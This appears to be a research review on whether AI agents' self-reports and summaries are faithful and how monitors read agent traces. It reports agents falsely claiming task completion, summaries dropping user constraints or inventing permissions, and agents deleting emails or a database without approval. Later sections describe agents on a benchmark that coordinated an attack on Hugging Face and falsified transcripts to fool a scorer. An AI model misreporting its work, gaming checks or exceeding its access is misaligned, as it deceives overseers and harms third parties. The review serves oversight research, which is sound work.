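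Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define a false claim of completion in a way that leaves intent out. They ask two yes-or-no questions about each run, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first, φ_exec, is whether the trace supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second, φ_report, is whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

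φ_exec < φ_report

Under this definition, a report is unfaithful when the agent reports success but the trace shows otherwise. An honest report of failure is faithful. So is a report of a workaround, such as using a different source when a file wouldn't open, if the agent clearly discloses it. The researchers do not treat a mismatch between the report and the trace as evidence of intentional deception.

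Instructions make a large difference to how often agents misreport their work. Xu and colleagues tested small open models on tasks that included impossible ones, such as reading a file that the agent couldn't open. Qwen3-8B wrote unfaithful reports in 80.9% of runs when told not to give up easily, 73.6% with neutral instructions and 33.1% when told to report limitations. Under the same instructions, the rates for Gemma 3 12B were 57.9%, 57.9% and 37.7%. Since the models reported failure more often when asked to, they probably had enough information to do so in many of the runs where they reported success.

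Some summaries are harder to explain as honest mistakes. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports that OpenAI examined the summaries two of its models wrote for themselves during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without saying so. OpenAI says better grading lowered the rate in later training.

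Model judges in the MCAIR study were little better at detecting unfaithful reports when they could read the agent's full trace. All the judges received the task and the files the agent produced. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average AUC of 0.78 with only the agent's final answer and 0.83 with the full trace, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.79 to 0.77. A simple classifier that read the agent model's internal activations reached 0.92. When the classifier signalled a high risk, software prompted the agent to re-examine its evidence. This reduced unfaithful reports under neutral instructions from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

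### Claims of completion by stronger agents

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested mostly larger models on harder work. They asked coding agents to build new agents, add features to existing ones or raise an agent's score on a benchmark. For the building and score-raising tasks, they compared the coding agents' final reports with their logs, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received. They did not count a report as wrong merely because the work later failed a hidden test.

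The records contradicted nine of the 61 final reports, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. A reviewer with little time might therefore start with the reports that claimed completion, almost a quarter of which were wrong. But 21 is a small sample, and the true error rate among reports that admit incomplete work could be as high as 13%.

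One of the nine reports described the wrong version of the work. GPT-5.5 listed improvements it had made to a program file in its fourth attempt, such as safer ways of writing results. The benchmark automatically delivered the third attempt because it had scored higher, and the file in that attempt was identical to the original. In another case, Qwen3.6 said that its web research agent was complete and all its citations worked, although it had received feedback one round earlier that no citations matched.

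The agents that received new features from the coding agents also misreported their own results. In 13 of 33 deliveries, the modified agent reported at least one outcome that its logs or the state of the system contradicted. One agent reported that it had applied a change to its workspace exactly once, but the records showed it had never applied the change there.

| Study | What counts as wrong | Rate |
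|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A report with any claim that the records contradict or don't support | 162 of 435 (37%) |
| Wang and colleagues, building agents | A final report whose claim of completion the records contradict | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Same study, raising scores | The same | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Same study, adding features | A delivered agent that misreports an outcome in at least one test | 13 of 33 (39%) |
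| Xu and colleagues, neutral instructions | A run that claims completion without support from the trace | 58% and 74% |

The rates differ partly because the studies count different things. A SWE-chat report can contain many claims, and a single unsupported one makes it unfaithful. The AgentSWE figures for final reports count only outright contradictions about completion. The MCAIR rates are high partly because some tasks were deliberately made impossible. These figures don't tell a company how often its own agents' reports are wrong, but together they suggest that wrong reports are common enough for a company to check any report before relying on it for an important decision.

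These rates also don't apply to summaries that a separate model writes from the trace. Anthropic's figures of 96% for accuracy and 98% for completeness measure whether a summary would support one particular decision, which is an easier standard than having no unsupported claims. A separate model isn't describing its own work, so it has no reason to defend that work and can't confuse its own plan with the result. But it can still repeat the agent's mistakes if it relies on the agent's messages. A model that summarised the Biome run from those messages might well have written that the code passed its checks.

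### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an organisation for software entrepreneurs, was using it in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. In an 18 July post on X, which The Stack reproduced, he wrote that the agent had deleted his company's entire database.

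The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. In a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that it had called a rollback impossible and said that it had destroyed every version of the database. He added: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." According to Replit's instructions, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses "any database changes". Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on 20 July that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

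Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known about the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025). This mistake made the damage look worse than it was, so it doesn't fit the usual pattern of overstated success. But a user who believed the agent would have given up on data that Replit could restore. The false claim also spread to California Insider, whose article quotes Masad's post but still says that Lemkin had "no ability to roll back the changes".

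### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Agents on long tasks also rely on summaries of their own work. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after context compaction, the summary is the agent's only record of the history it replaced, and the next summary builds on that one.

These summaries are written so that work can continue. The compaction prompt for OpenAI's Codex, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), lists what to include: progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences, next steps and any data needed to continue. The list doesn't include mistakes or failed attempts, so a monitor that reads only the summary might find no sign of them.

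Summaries omit constraints even when the prompt asks to include them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents software to rebuild under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original program. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

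Good results can hide this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they compacted their history often or rarely, because they could recover most of what they needed from their own files, though not the rules. But dropped rules don't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real SWE-chat sessions and found that summaries dropped 19% of the constraints users had given. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An instruction not to touch payment details would belong to the last group.

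Losing such an instruction can change what an agent does. After a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. The message may have contributed to the deletions, because the agent had not received it before compaction. Repeating the instruction in that message reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

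Across three wider sets of tests, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average, far fewer than in the SWE-chat sessions. One likely reason is that the researchers inserted most of the instructions into long, unrelated conversations, whereas developers' instructions usually concern the work at hand. The models also differed. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after each compaction raised retention above 90%.

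A summary can also add permissions that nobody gave. Chu tested two small open models and found false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3% of their summaries, and invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. In one run, a manager approved renaming an item and then withdrew the approval, but the summary recorded a conditional approval. The agent went ahead in two of four runs with that summary, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral text. An investigator with only the summary would have thought that the manager approved the change. Across 120 runs, replacing false permissions cut unauthorised actions from 24 to seven, though the effect was weaker in a later set (17 to 11 of 48). *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that nobody can detect such errors from the compacted history alone.

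Summaries may also hide signs that an agent should stop. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared model-written summaries with a simpler method that replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns per run with summaries, 44 with placeholders and 50 with the full history. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, runs were 15% longer with summaries than with the full history. The researchers suggest that the summaries hid failures that would have led the agent to give up sooner. Run lengths alone can't confirm this, because an agent might also repeat work that its summary left out. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, placeholders lengthened the runs instead.

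An agent taking over unfinished work sometimes does better with a short account than with the full record. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents and had others take over from the raw trace, summary notes, structured notes or the project's files alone. Only the agent with the raw trace succeeded in one task, while only the agent with structured notes succeeded in another, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and what remained uncertain. Short notes sometimes failed because they left out an exact test command or a warning.

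Repeated summarising is more clearly harmful. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that passed on rules they had worked out. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and it disappeared when each new summary drew on the original record. This works only if the agent's software has kept that record.

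## Whether monitors catch more when they are shown more

A monitor can read an agent's full trace or a shorter version of it. Several studies have found monitors that did worse as the record got longer. In theory, reading the full trace can't make a monitor do worse, because it could ignore everything the shorter version leaves out, but language models are often bad at ignoring things.

### When the full record helps

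The clearest gains from a fuller record come from short runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer support desk where a script handles each request correctly in six steps, then made 300 faulty runs by altering one step of a correct run each time. In one type of fault, the agent refunds the right amount without checking whether the customer is eligible, and the customer gets the same reply as in the correct run.

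Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. A model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

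Part of this gain came from the instructions. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between how often it flagged these faults and how often it flagged the matching correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100. The full record also did little to help the model catch faults in the reply itself, such as an invented promise, which it caught in only 18% of cases. A smaller model was no use because it flagged every correct run.

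### What goes wrong in long runs

Real runs are often much longer than six steps. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes each friend and pays them. The monitor read the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its private reasoning, and scored each run from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The researchers padded the runs with irrelevant email and file searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens. They made two versions of each run, identical except that the bad one contained a specific violation, such as paying the wrong person or breaking a spending limit.

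Their main measure is the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = mean score of bad runs − mean score of harmless runs

A monitor that gives bad runs an average score of 4.2 and harmless runs an average of 2.0 has a gap of 2.2. A gap near zero means the scores don't separate the two groups on average, and a negative gap means harmless runs score higher. For standard monitors, the gap was negative in runs longer than 30,000 tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, it fell to almost zero in runs longer than 50,000 tokens.

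The researchers blame overload, because a model that loses track of what happened starts to treat everything as suspicious. The monitor's instructions may also have contributed. Under them, actions without explicit authorisation counted as suspicious only if the agent shared sensitive information or used it for a harmful purpose. That could explain why the monitor did poorly on broken spending limits at every length.

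Some monitors also refused to judge runs. When an agent had split a prohibited payment into smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 would not judge any run shorter than 40,000 tokens, and it refused most longer ones too. The researchers think it mistook the request for a request to help launder money.

Newer models still have trouble with long records. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger note that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. They found that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. The models could spot an obvious bad action if the transcript ended right after it, so Martin and Roger tried inserting a reminder after every tool call to look for such actions. The reminders helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones.

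Longer sessions affect some monitors more than others. Xu gave seven monitors enough evidence to detect a leaked personal detail and lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. A company therefore has to test its monitor on runs as long as those the monitor will read in practice.

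### Separating the facts from the judgment

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues tried to fix the problem by splitting the monitor's work between two models. The first reads the whole run and extracts the relevant facts into a structured list, which they call a ledger. They describe its job neutrally, as reading a log, and don't ask it whether anything is wrong. The second reads only the ledger, compares it with a set of safety rules and gives the suspicion score.

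With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the gap in the longest runs from about zero to more than 1.5 for most types of violation. All seven Claude models in the study got better at detecting broken spending limits. The neutral instructions also prevented the refusals, but they sometimes made split payments look so ordinary that the second model didn't recognise the problem. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the harder types.

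A monitor with a gap of 1.5 between its average scores for bad and harmless runs can still miss many bad runs. Suppose it gives every harmless run a 2, half of the bad runs a 5 and the other half a 2. The gap is 1.5, but half of the bad runs get the same score as the harmless ones.

The ledger method also had an advantage that a company might lack. The researchers told the first model what kind of fact to extract for each type of violation. In the supplier case, someone would have had to tell it to list changes to payment details. Nagarajan and colleagues' ledgers are a fairer test because a model wrote them without being given the rules. Monitors did better with those ledgers than with the full runs in only half of the comparisons.

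### Selecting original passages

In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, Arike and colleagues (2026) found that current model monitors often do better with less information. One way to show a monitor less is to give it selected passages from the original log instead of a rewritten version. An extract of the supplier run would either contain the new account number exactly as the agent sent it or leave it out.

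In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared this approach with two others. They tested monitors on two kinds of misuse: harmful goals that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, and malicious instructions hidden in a tool's result. One monitor read only the agent's current message, another read the full history up to that point, and a third scored passages that a model had quoted from the history. All three monitors used Gemma 4 26B. A monitor's first alarm counted as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The table shows results with a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

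| What the monitor read | Split requests: flagged | Well timed | Hidden instructions: flagged | Well timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Full history | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quoted passages | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor shown only the current message did worst on every measure, so too little context clearly hurts performance. Monitors given quoted passages did about as well overall as those given the full history, but quoting required two model calls per message instead of one. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the same runs they used for the test.

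### The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph

A model that selects passages can leave out the important one. Sun, Yan and colleagues propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), which uses a fixed program instead, so its output depends only on the record and the program's rules.

The program first divides the trace into pieces of evidence, each of which is either a paragraph of an agent's message or a tool call with its result. It keeps the original text and position of every piece. It then uses explicit links, such as tool-call identifiers and replies, to connect each user request with the agent's actions and response. Finally, it groups these by task, marks the latest task as current, and notes where one task refers to another.

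In the supplier run, the clerk's request to correct an address would probably appear next to the API call and the agent's closing message. A monitor would be more likely to detect that the call included a bank account number, because it would not have to connect messages 40 steps apart.

For traces, this method mostly rearranges the record instead of shortening it, but it leaves out the opening system instructions and any user message that it can't link to an action. If the company's system instructions told the agent never to change payment details, the monitor would not see that rule.

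### The three parts of AgentMonBench

Sun, Yan and colleagues tested the method on AgentMonBench, a set of 300 examples from software work. It has three equal parts:

- **SpecGAP** removes 484 requirements from the documents that describe 100 software projects. The monitor has to find important behaviour in the code that the documents no longer mention.
- **SilentSwap** makes five changes to the code of each of 100 projects. Each change contradicts the project's documents but still passes its existing tests, and the monitor has to find it.
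- **FeedbackTrace** uses 100 real conversations between developers and coding agents, cut off just before the developer objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that the agent should have asked the developer to confirm, and cite the evidence.

Only FeedbackTrace uses interaction traces, so it is the most relevant to agent logs. Two model judges scored each answer 1 if it matched the reference decision, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 otherwise. The table shows the monitor's average score with the original trace and with EBG, and the share of conversations in each case where it cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

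| Monitor | Score, original trace | Score, EBG | Correct evidence, original trace | Correct evidence, EBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 | 0.480 | 48% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.420 | 0.505 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 | 0.518 | 51% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.415 | 0.480 | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.460 | 0.485 | 53% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.258 | 0.280 | 34% | 37% |
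| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.493 | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 | 0.508 | 54% | 58% |

Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, followed closely by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved and GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse. With only 100 conversations, most of the smaller differences for individual models could be due to chance, but all eight models cited correct evidence more often with EBG. The best score was only a little above 0.5.

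Most of this improvement seems to come from how the evidence is organised. When the researchers stopped grouping the same evidence by request, Kimi K3's score fell by 0.080, almost as much as it had gained, and GLM-5.3's fell by 0.110, more than it had gained. This fits the result from Nagarajan and colleagues, whose monitor did about as well with the full run as with a ledger once it had to list the relevant actions first.

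Longer conversations were harder. For three of the monitors, the average rate of correct evidence with the original trace was 67% in the shortest third of conversations and 42% in the longest third, which had a median length of about 86,000 tokens. EBG raised the rate in the longest third to 53%. The long conversations may also have been harder for reasons other than length, since they were not padded copies of the short ones.

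### False alarms and missed decisions

In the main test, the monitors were told that every conversation contained a decision worth raising. Monitors in real use don't get this information, so Sun, Yan and colleagues also ran three of the tested monitors on 50 conversations with such a decision and 50 without.

| Monitor | Recall, original trace | Recall, EBG | False alarms, original trace | False alarms, EBG |
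|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest recall, but it flagged almost everything. With the original traces, no monitor's recall exceeded its false alarm rate by more than ten points. EBG widened that gap to 38 points for GLM-5.3, mainly because the monitor raised fewer false alarms. This is a much larger benefit than the main scores suggest, although the result comes from only 100 conversations.

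In every FeedbackTrace failure by these three monitors with EBG, the monitor had the complete reference evidence in its input but chose the wrong decision or described it badly. The test included only cases that someone could recognise from the trace, so it measures how well monitors use evidence, not how often logs lack it. More reasoning might have helped, since six of the eight monitors in the main test ran with reasoning switched off and the other two used a low setting.

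In the two code-based parts, EBG chooses which code to display. This usually helped, and all eight monitors got better at locating the altered code in SilentSwap. But EBG sometimes selected too little. In 15–24% of the monitors' failures to locate a change, the monitor had picked the right file but EBG had left out the relevant lines. The type of selection also matters. With RepoGraph, an older method that shows each function with its neighbours in the code, seven of the eight monitors were worse at finding missing requirements than with ordinary searching.

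The researchers also built EBG into a review tool for OpenAI's Codex and ran each of five research tasks once with the tool and once without it. In one task, Codex reported that a check of an outside service had passed, but the check had reused an old response and never contacted the service. With the tool, Codex found this in its records and reported that the live connection remained unverified. The tool also added checklists and prompts to review the work, so these cases don't show how much EBG itself contributed.

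### Judging step by step

A monitor meant to stop harm has to decide while the agent is still working, so it can't read the rest of the run. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how much this matters for finding errors in reasoning. They collected 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics questions, each set out in numbered steps. Eight monitors judged each solution both as a whole and one step at a time with the later steps hidden.

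| | Whole solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Flawed solutions missed | 38% | 42% |
| Flawed solutions where the monitor named the first wrong step | 26% | 20% |

The monitors did slightly worse when they judged solutions step by step, but the comparison changed several things at once. The step-by-step monitors could not see the conclusion, and they made a separate decision at every step. One flagged step was enough to flag the whole solution, so longer solutions had more chances of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless ten-step runs and 55% of harmless 40-step runs. Physics solutions also differ from agent runs because they contain no tool calls and nobody is trying to hide anything.

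Still, a benchmark that gives monitors the entire trace may overstate how much they detect in use. In the supplier run, the trace might include a later email thanking the clerk for the new bank details, but a monitor deciding whether to approve the API call would not have that email yet. Results from Pramod and colleagues also suggest that such benchmarks can overstate detection. Their monitor with the full history flagged 94% of the runs with split requests, but its first alarm was well timed in only 43%. Most of the badly timed alarms came before the agent had done anything harmful and would have interrupted the user unnecessarily.

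Information about the outcome can also make a monitor look better at checking steps than it is. When Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors the correct answer to each question, balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Almost all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, which a monitor can reject without reading the steps. Recall didn't improve for the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The supplier run resembles these 24 solutions because the agent did correct the address.

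### Showing less and storing less

These results support showing a monitor less, but not keeping shorter logs. Every ledger, extract and set of quotes above came from a full record. Deleting that record can't make a monitor that reads only an extract more accurate, because the extract is the same either way. None of these studies tested what happens when the full record is gone.

When EBG left out the altered lines in SilentSwap, anyone could still check the code because the trace had been kept. Similarly, a later instruction to list changes to payment details helps only if the trace still contains them. Privacy and cost may still be good reasons to delete a trace, but the company then can't use it to build a better extract.

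### A direct comparison

None of these studies compares the trace, an extract and a summary of the same runs, with the same monitor and budget. Such an experiment could start with several hundred real runs of about 10,000 to 500,000 tokens each. The researchers would make two versions of each run, as Mohammadi did, one in which the agent corrects only the supplier's address and one in which it also changes the bank account without permission. They would then prepare an extract and a summary of every version, using a model or program that was not given any information about which violation the monitor would look for.

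The token budget should include the tokens used to prepare the text. Nagarajan and colleagues' ledgers saved tokens only when the monitor had several rules to check, so the researchers should report results for one question and for several. When preparing and reading an extract or summary takes fewer tokens than reading the trace, the monitor could use the remaining tokens to reread the shorter version or look up passages in the original.

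For each text, the researchers would record whether it still contained the new account number. If the number was missing, the monitor had little chance of detecting the change. If the number was there and the monitor still missed the change, the remedy would be better instructions, better organisation or a better model. They would also repeat the test with each run cut off just before the API call takes effect, to see what a live monitor could have stopped.

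The main result would be recall at the same low false alarm rate for all three kinds of text. Measuring that rate takes many harmless runs. Mohammadi's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true rate could be as high as 3.6%, or 36,000 false alarms in a million runs. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 harmless runs without a false alarm. Distinguishing 80% recall from 90% would take about 200 bad runs, or possibly fewer because every monitor would judge the same runs.

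## What investigators could and could not establish after the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Nobody has run that comparison, but investigators of a real incident faced the same choice between full traces and summaries. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attacking agents reached its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the agents' discussion concerned tasks that may be impossible. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

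Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards and did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

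### The evidence and its gaps

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the model's raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. They could not test the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

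The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for points where an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed that its actions were evenly spaced in between. To test this, they removed each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are less reliable in long stretches without one. Such errors hardly affect a timeline measured in days, but they can make it unclear which agent discovered something first.

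Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended early. Others were missing a stretch because the agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, had reset to an earlier state. These resets also erased the agent's memory of that stretch, but not the messages it had posted. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

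Agents may also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since by then they had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw an attempt succeed, and they think tampering is unlikely to have affected the copy much.

### Tracing messages back to their senders

The message board was a separate record, so the investigators used it to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. If the transcripts had been complete, they would have found all 100 actions.

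The investigators first tried this with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The results were poor, and OpenAI confirmed them with a larger sample. OpenAI then used a simpler rule to select almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The new set included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that came from the two models involved and mentioned the board's location.

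| Transcripts | Who traced the messages | Messages traced to a sender |
|---|---|---|
| About 285 | The investigators | 3 of 15 about the attack |
| The same | OpenAI, with a more detailed search | 6 of the same 15 |
| The same | OpenAI, with a larger sample | 25% of about 300 about the attack |
| About 1,300 | The investigators | 99 of 100 on any subject |

In the last test, the investigators found the exact action for 93 of 100 messages, a likely sender for six more, and neither for one. Their detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the second group, which would bring the total to 101. METR concludes that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. These figures are plausible, but the sample is small. With one failure in 100, the first share could be as low as 95%, and with seven missing actions, the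 second could be as low as 87%.

The method also measures only activity on the main board. Agents communicated in other places, though the investigators' searches suggest they used those places much less. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board would probably be missing from both the sample of messages and the final set of transcripts.

The extra transcripts changed the findings considerably. "PHASEONE" was part of the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others, but with the smaller set, the investigators had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

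OpenAI's rule for finding signs of the intrusion was sensible, and the people who wrote it after the attack knew what had happened, but it still missed most of the relevant activity. The random sample of messages exposed the problem, and OpenAI could correct it only because it had kept the other transcripts. Anyone who keeps only selected runs may be unable to correct a similar mistake.

METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, before its second visit, but OpenAI kept to the existing set because collecting more would take substantial time. METR sent another proposal on 13 August, after the tracing results, and OpenAI agreed to most of it the next day. Investigators who rely on a company to choose the records need some way to check that choice, and few incidents will leave a message board they can use for this, as this one did.

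The incident is also evidence against logging less. The final set came from searching the transcripts for a piece of text. If OpenAI had logged only the default OpenTelemetry fields, which leave out messages and tool arguments, that search would have found nothing. But the agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board, so keeping any copy of it was dangerous.

OpenAI let the investigators read everything on its premises but limited what they could publish. For example, they could quote only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. This tiered access worked fairly well, but the investigators wrote much of the report elsewhere, and in several places they say they could no longer check a detail because they had left the building.

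### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that agents falsified. In one of them, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they wanted to be able to fool it. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

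All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed several cases they knew about, and more skilful falsifications would be harder to find. The investigators argue that if agents had gone on to falsify records on a large scale, some cases of moderate severity would have turned up. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a few well-hidden cases.

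The transcript showed an agent preparing a falsification, so a careful reader of the full trace might have noticed it. A summary listing the commands the agent had run would probably have repeated the false one.

OpenAI seems to contradict this finding. It says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Yet the falsified outputs are in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log, but neither report says whether they do. A record of commands kept where the agents could not alter it could settle the question.

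### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to get through them. The investigators had six days on site, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which cost about $400,000 in model use.

The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. In each search, the model went through every part of every transcript, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, examined some transcripts further, and wrote a report. The investigators read these reports and opened some of the original passages.

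This method is close to Anthropic's hierarchical summarization and had similar strengths. The investigators could trace projects that involved hundreds of agents, which nobody could have done by reading a few transcripts closely. But the agents doing the analysis wrote well over a thousand pages. That was more than the investigators could read, and they did not have time to use much of the material from several of the searches.

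The analysis agents also made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a third, subtler mistake, an analysis agent did not make clear that a code submission was malicious and deceptive. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit the code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it sound like a routine test. When the investigators asked another agent to review the episode, it replied that the first analysis agent might have *overstated* the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR says the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A summary written from that point of view can describe each event correctly and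 still make it sound harmless.

Some results also depended heavily on how the investigators defined their searches. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser searches, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%. A search for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

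Using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the logs created a further risk, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

The investigators defend their use of AI agents by saying that, without them, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They also say that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Both claims seem right. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but they did not score a random sample of the agents' reports against the transcripts, so nobody knows how many mistakes remain. The most reliable findings rest on original passages the investigators read themselves, or on a separate record such as the message board.

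### Why the agents attacked

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says that they were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because protecting the answers better would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

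METR bases its explanation on an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An analysis agent judged that about 60 of them mainly wanted information about the scorer, and that about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR's explanation is still better supported than OpenAI's, because METR's report quotes agents reasoning about the scorer at length. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. Readers therefore have little evidence in that report with which to test OpenAI's explanation.

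### Warnings before the attack

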